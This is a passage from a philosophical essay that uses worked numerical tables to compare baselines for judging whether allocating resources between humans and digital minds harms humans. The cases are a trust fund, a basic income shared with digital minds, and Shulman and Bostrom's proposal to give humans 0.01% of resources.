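Applied to resources, this suggests keeping two accounts of the same payment, one of what the trustees owed and one of how people's lives went. A record in units of money can also miss something important. Suppose the trustees pay each human 120 units on condition that she campaigns for their favourite politician, and she can't live without the money. The accounts would show the same 120 as before, but on Garnett's view her life is worse in one respect, because she now has to serve the trustees' purposes to get the money.

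### Which losses the constraint covers

Recording losses first is useful mainly because both sides can use the record. A human who thinks the fund belongs to her and a trustee who thinks the digital minds earned their pay can both accept that the decision left her with 30 units less than forecast. Like any empirical baseline, the record also includes justified losses, so trustees who were right to pay the digital minds may still notice that a human can no longer afford her rent.

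The drawback is that we can't tell from the record when the constraint against harming applies. If the constraint covered every loss compared with every alternative, it would forbid any division of the fund. If it covers only losses compared with one default, someone has to justify that default. Beckers and Richens leave this to the user of their definitions.

We could avoid choosing by giving every loss some weight instead of forbidding any, but this would protect humans less than a constraint would. With λ at 4, the trustees may take from humans whenever digital minds gain more than five times what humans lose, and a super-beneficiary might gain a hundred times as much. Raising λ to 1,000 would rule out that transfer, but not one to a mind that gained 2,000 times as much. Only a constraint that holds regardless of the size of the gain would protect humans from every super-beneficiary.

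Such a rule can't apply to every loss, so its supporters have to say which losses it covers. They might choose losses that break a promise or leave someone without enough to live on. Both choices bring back a moral standard, but by then everyone can see how many units each human lost and relative to which baseline.

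## Judging two proposed allocations

The trustees of the fund paid each human 120 units and each digital mind 20. The table compares those payments with the main baselines.

| Baseline | Kind | Each human | Payment of 120 | Each digital mind | Payment of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's payment | Empirical | 100 | 20 above | 0 | 20 above |
| No work by digital minds | Empirical | 100 | 20 above | 0 | 20 above |
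| Published forecast | Empirical | 150 | 30 below | 0 | 20 above |
| Normal share, digital minds as machinery | Empirical | 150 | 30 below | 0 | 20 above |
| Normal share, digital minds as employees | Empirical | 120 | Equal | 20 | Equal |
| No payments without the trustees | Empirical | 0 | 120 above | 0 | 20 above |
| Forecast corrected for wages of 20 | Mixed | 120 | Equal | 20 | Equal |
| Human joint ownership | Moralized | 150 | 30 below | 0 | 20 above |
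| Own product | Moralized | 100 | 20 above | About 33 | About 13 below |
| Equal shares | Moralized | 60 | 60 above | 60 | 40 below |
| Guaranteed minimum | Moralized | 50 | 70 above | 2 | 18 above |
| Largest possible share | Moralized | 150 | 30 below | 100 | 80 below |

Humans receive less than four of these baselines would give them. All four set the human share at 150 units, which humans could receive only if the digital minds got nothing. So someone who says that the trustees harmed the humans has to defend a baseline above 120 units, which would mean giving each digital mind less than 20.

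### The procedure

We can judge any proposed division in seven steps:

1. State what each human and each digital mind receives, how many of each there are, and what the total is.
2. Work out the empirical figures: what each recipient had before, what a dated forecast gave her, and what she would have had without the decision.
3. Check whether any of these figures depends on a wrong. The slave case showed that a routine injustice makes a poor baseline.
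4. State what each recipient is owed, by whom and why, without mentioning harm.
5. Replace "harms" with "gives less than is owed" throughout the argument. If a premise now assumes the conclusion, the argument is circular.
6. Apply the same rule to the digital minds, and check that everyone's baselines add up to no more than the total. Patten's dilemma is a warning at this step, because a rule that counts every avoidable shortfall as harm merely renames the duty to help.
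7. Report the loss, with its baseline, separately from what is owed.

For the fund, the report could read: "Each human received 20 units more than last year and 30 fewer than the published forecast, which assumed that the digital minds would work unpaid. The trustees owed each human those 30 units only if the humans own the whole yield or had a valid promise of 150 units each."

### An equal basic income

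Shulman and Bostrom's basic income case is harder, because fast-multiplying digital minds have an equal claim to the money. Many people have proposed a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, to support humans who lose their jobs to AI. The digital minds could begin multiplying early. One reason, which Caviola and Saad collected from their respondents, is that training a digital mind costs much more than running it, so whoever creates one may soon run thousands or millions of copies.

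Suppose a government has 1,000 units a year for a basic income and pays 10 humans 100 each. Then 90 digital minds join as equal claimants but add nothing to the budget. A human needs 50 units a year to live, and a digital mind needs 1 to keep running. The equal stipend is now 1,000 ÷ 100, or 10 units.

| | Each of 10 humans | Each of 90 digital minds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal stipend | 10 | 10 |
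| Compared with the past payment | 90 below | 10 above |
| Compared with an equal share | Equal | Equal |
| Compared with needs | 40 below | 9 above |

The past payment of 100 units to each human passes the check for injustice, since no digital minds existed then to be left out. But it doesn't follow that the government still owes each human 100. Similarly, an only child who has to give up half her bedroom when a brother is born hasn't been wronged. If the humans kept their 100 units each, every digital mind would shut down for lack of the one unit it needs.

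If everyone is owed an equal share, the government has given everyone what it owes them, yet all ten humans starve. The equal share rule isn't circular, it treats humans and digital minds alike, and its baselines add up to exactly 1,000. A rule can therefore pass all these tests and still be a terrible basis for distributing a basic income.

A guaranteed minimum gives a better verdict. Meeting everyone's needs takes 10 × 50 + 90 × 1 = 590 units, which leaves 410 units. The equal stipend leaves the humans 400 units short in total, while the digital minds have 810 more than they need. The government could keep everyone alive by moving about half of that surplus to the humans.

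The minimum should be the baseline here because it reflects how the money affects people's lives. A human whose payment fell from 100 to 60 would lose 40 units but could still eat, while the equal stipend leaves her 40 units short of what she needs and unable to eat. People who disagree about who owns the budget, or whether history matters, can still agree that nobody should starve while there is enough for everyone.

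A basic income is a scheme for helping people, so a government that lets ten recipients starve has designed it badly, whether or not we call the shortfall a harm. To invoke the constraint against harming, we need a further premise, such as a law or a human right under which the government owes each human 50 units.

The minimum also leaves open how to divide the other 410 units. If the government splits them equally, each recipient gets another 4.1, so a human ends up with 54.1 and a digital mind with 5.1. Each human still loses 45.9 units. That loss may be hard on someone who has planned around 100, but it's much easier to justify than starvation.

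### Equal status without equal stipends

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that non-discrimination doesn't require equal stipends. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others can't claim, and few people think this discriminates unfairly against everyone else. A government may likewise pay humans more than digital minds if humans need more.

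This is a good objection to treating the equal stipend as the natural result of equal status. Bostrom and Shulman accept in their later paper that two beings with the same moral status may deserve different treatment if their interests differ. In the original paper they considered an unequal stipend, but one that goes to whoever would benefit most. One unit keeps a digital mind running for a year and a human alive for about a week, so this rule would fund the digital minds first. That would take only 90 units if there were 90 of them, but the whole budget if there were 1,000.

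In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) give another reason not to simply extend human arrangements to digital minds. They argue that an AI system could be a person with valid claims on society even if it felt nothing, but that its claims would differ from ours. For example, it would not need health care, though it might need someone to maintain its hardware. It might also split into many duplicates and merge them again.

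Digital minds could easily exploit an equal stipend by splitting. Suppose only one of 11 claimants is a digital mind, and each claimant receives about 91 units. If the digital mind splits into 90 copies just before the payment and merges them afterwards, it collects 900 units. Under a guaranteed minimum, the same trick would bring in 90 units, and less if the government checked how long the copies had to run.

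But the minimum also fails when there are too many claimants. The budget can support ten humans and 500 digital minds. With 600 digital minds, basic needs come to 1,100 units, more than the budget. The disability comparison no longer helps, because whatever the government does, someone's basic needs will go unmet. Meeting one human's needs then takes resources that could meet the needs of 50 digital minds.

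Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a basic income that included digital minds would require limits on reproduction much sooner than one for humans alone. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* makes a similar point about legal protection, since copying digital minds may be cheap even if protecting them is not. It adds that whoever creates such minds takes on responsibilities like a parent's duty to help meet a child's basic needs. Shulman and Bostrom propose that creators post a bond, which would make the creators pay. Anyone who wanted to add 100 digital minds to the 500 would have to set aside 100 units a year, and the humans would keep their 50 each.

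The result depends heavily on the figures, and the forum critic complains that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will need fewer resources than humans to stay alive. If a digital mind also needed 50 units, the 100 recipients would need 5,000, and the government could support only 20 of them. Allocating by need would then no longer favour humans.

### Giving humans 0.01%

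In the basic income case the budget stays the same. Shulman and Bostrom's best-known proposal is for a world in which digital minds make it grow enormously. They compare three policies:

- Policy A gives all resources to humans.
- Policy B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

They think C is about 99.99% as good as B for a utilitarian, and perhaps at least 90% as good as A for ordinary humans. If A and B are equally likely without an agreement, and each side gets almost nothing under the other's favourite, each faces a gamble worth about 50% as much as its own favourite. Both should therefore prefer C. Even humans who were 85% sure of getting A should accept it.

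This argument is about what to agree to before anyone knows who will have more power, so it doesn't show that humans are owed 0.01%, or that they are owed no more. Shulman and Bostrom also note that the agreement has to last once digital minds outnumber humans. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold it. Some people would object to designing minds to consent, as they would to engineering a child's values. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no obvious default to leave unchanged.

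### How much growth humans would need

If total resources grow by a factor of *g*, a 0.01% share gives humans *g* ÷ 10,000 times the present total. Assuming that humans now hold almost everything, they keep what they have only if *g* is at least 10,000. If the human population doubled in the meantime, *g* would have to be 20,000 to keep each person's holdings the same.

Suppose humanity now holds 100 units of resources and requires 20 for its basic needs, and that total resources would only have doubled without digital minds. If resources grow a thousand-fold, the total is 100,000 units and humans receive 10. If they grow a million-fold, the total is 100 million units and humans receive 10,000.

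| Baseline for all humans together | 1,000-fold growth: humans get 10 | 1,000,000-fold growth: humans get 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present holdings (100) | 90 below | 9,900 above |
| No digital minds, or own product (200) | 190 below | 9,800 above |
| Guaranteed minimum (20) | 10 below | 9,980 above |
| Equal shares, with 9,999 digital minds per human | Equal | Equal |
| Everything to humans (policy A or joint ownership) | 99,990 below | 99,990,000 below |

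A policy that leaves humans with a 0.01% share of resources can be a catastrophe or a huge gain for them, depending on how much the economy grows. After thousand-fold growth, they can't meet their basic needs, but after million-fold growth, they have 100 times what they have now.

Policy C counts as harming humans however much resources grow only if the baseline is that humans get everything. That baseline is suspect because, by Shulman and Bostrom's own account, digital minds make the extra wealth possible. If they have a claim to be paid for their work, policy A has the same defect as the fund's forecast. If the baseline is equal shares, the judgment depends on how many digital minds there are per human. With only 999, humans would be due 0.1%, ten times what policy C gives them.

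Present holdings don't depend on anything digital minds do, so they are a better test of whether humans lose. But a loss of 90 units isn't necessarily an injustice. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* discusses a similar argument that someone might make about biologically enhanced humans, that the harms outweigh the benefits because some of the harms are matters of justice. Anyone who argues this way about policy C has to show that humans have a right to what they now hold.

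The policy's effect also depends on which resources it covers. Land on Earth won't grow 10,000-fold, and 0.01% of it is about 15,000 square kilometres, or less than two square metres per person. But Bostrom and Shulman note that most of the solar system's resources are in space. Humans could keep the whole Earth and still hold far less than 0.01% of the total. For most people, that would be very different from a policy that applied the percentage to each resource separately, including their homes.

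### Would 0.01% be nearly as good as everything?

The forum critic objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they reach the 90% figure. Presumably they think that once people are very rich, more resources hardly improve their lives. The critic points out that Bostrom was less sure of this in an earlier paper, which suggested that people might invent new ways of living extremely well that take a lot of resources.

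The figure depends on how quickly the value of wealth levels off. Suppose the quality of human life is *x* ÷ (1 + *x*), where *x* is human wealth as a multiple of today's. Life today scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as wealth grows. After million-fold growth, *x* is 100 under policy C, which scores about 0.99. Policy A scores almost 1, so C is about 99% as good as A. After thousand-fold growth, *x* is only 0.1 under C, which makes it about 9% as good. Under this formula, C is 90% as good as A only if resources grow at least about 90,000-fold.

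If instead every tenfold increase in wealth improves life by the same amount, million-fold growth brings six such improvements under A and two under C, so humans get a third as much improvement under C as under A. If value is proportional to wealth, C is 0.01% as good as A however much resources grow.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives some support to both sides. It holds that a small share of the universe could give people with easily satisfied values nearly everything they want. For example, one group could turn the Milky Way into its ideal society while utilitarians settled the other galaxies. But it also suggests that enormous wealth might lead people to focus on the desires that keep growing with resources. In that case, the people who eventually receive 0.01% may find it meagre, even if it looks generous today.

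Other objections concern the 99.99%. The forum critic doubts that some minds can feel more intense pleasure than any human, and worries that a mind which never gets bored might repeat one pleasure forever. If the best lives contain a balance of different goods, such a mind may not be a super-beneficiary. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw on John Rawls's philosophy to argue that the state should not weigh citizens' claims by how intensely they want things. On that view, a digital mind's efficiency at producing well-being wouldn't entitle it to a larger share, and policy B would lose most of its appeal.

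The critic also objects to the name of Shulman and Bostrom's "principle of substrate non-discrimination". The principle requires equal status only for beings with the same conscious experience, so someone who thinks only biological brains are conscious can accept it and give digital minds nothing. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* makes nearly the opposite objection. It argues that Shulman and Bostrom's later paper is too conservative and too quick to treat digital minds like people, and compares their approach to updating a declaration of human rights for a world where the declaration's basic concepts may no longer apply.

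### Adding a floor

Some of the risk in policy C comes from stating the human portion only as a percentage. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests tying a basic income to a total such as the economy's output, which lets recipients share in growth. But a percentage can't protect them if growth is disappointing. A fixed amount can, but it leaves them further and further behind when growth is fast.

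Bostrom and Shulman's later paper lists three minimum levels for humans, ordered from the strongest case to the weakest: everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, each person should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and existing humanity should control a significant fraction of those resources, such as 10%. For 8 billion people, the quadrillionths add up to 0.0008%, about a twelfth of what policy C gives. If humans had 10%, total resources would need to grow only tenfold for humans to keep as much as they have now.

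The promise of a fantastically good life fixes the amount people get rather than their share. We could combine it with policy C by giving humans 0.01% or a guaranteed amount, whichever is more. After thousand-fold growth, a floor at basic needs would raise the human portion from 10 units to 20, leaving the digital minds 99,980 of the 100,000. A floor at present holdings would keep humans from ending up poorer than they are now and leave the digital minds 99,900, which is less than a thousandth below what they would otherwise have. If growth were much slower, the floor would take a larger share of the total, but humans would also need it most then.

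### Common errors

Many bad arguments about these cases change the baseline halfway through. A critic might say, "Humans will give up 99.99% of all resources. People who give up nearly everything can't feed themselves. So humans will go hungry." The first sentence compares what humans will have with what they would have under policy A, which gives them everything. The second is true only of people who give up nearly everything they have now. After million-fold growth, humans who gave up 99.99% of what policy A offered would still be 100 times richer than today.

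People also measure harm to humans against a forecast and harm to digital minds against a minimum. In the basic income case, a defender of humans might say that each human expected 100 units and each digital mind needs only 1. These baselines add up to 1,090 units, 90 more than the government has. Even if the government had 1,090 units, the defender would have to explain why expectations count for humans but not for digital minds, who would get only enough to keep running. A defender of digital minds makes the same mistake in reverse by saying that humans have all they need under policy C, while digital minds would suffer a loss if they got less than the planned 99.99%.

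Another error is to call a smaller gain a loss without naming the comparison. Suppose humans hold 100 units today, resources grow a million-fold, and negotiators cut the human share from a proposed 0.02% to 0.01%. A journalist might report that humans have lost 10,000 units. That is true compared with the earlier proposal, but humans still end up with 9,900 more units than they hold today. The opposite mistake, calling a loss a smaller gain, is more dangerous. If resources grow only a thousand-fold, a 0.01% share costs humans nine-tenths of what they had, but an official might say they are merely gaining less than digital minds.

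Finally, humanity's total doesn't show how much each person gets. If a thousandth of the population took 99.9% of the 10,000 units, everyone else would share 10, about half of what they need. Bostrom and Shulman are right to ask for a "broad distribution" of humanity's 10%. A floor would need the same condition, so we have to set it per person if it is to protect individuals.
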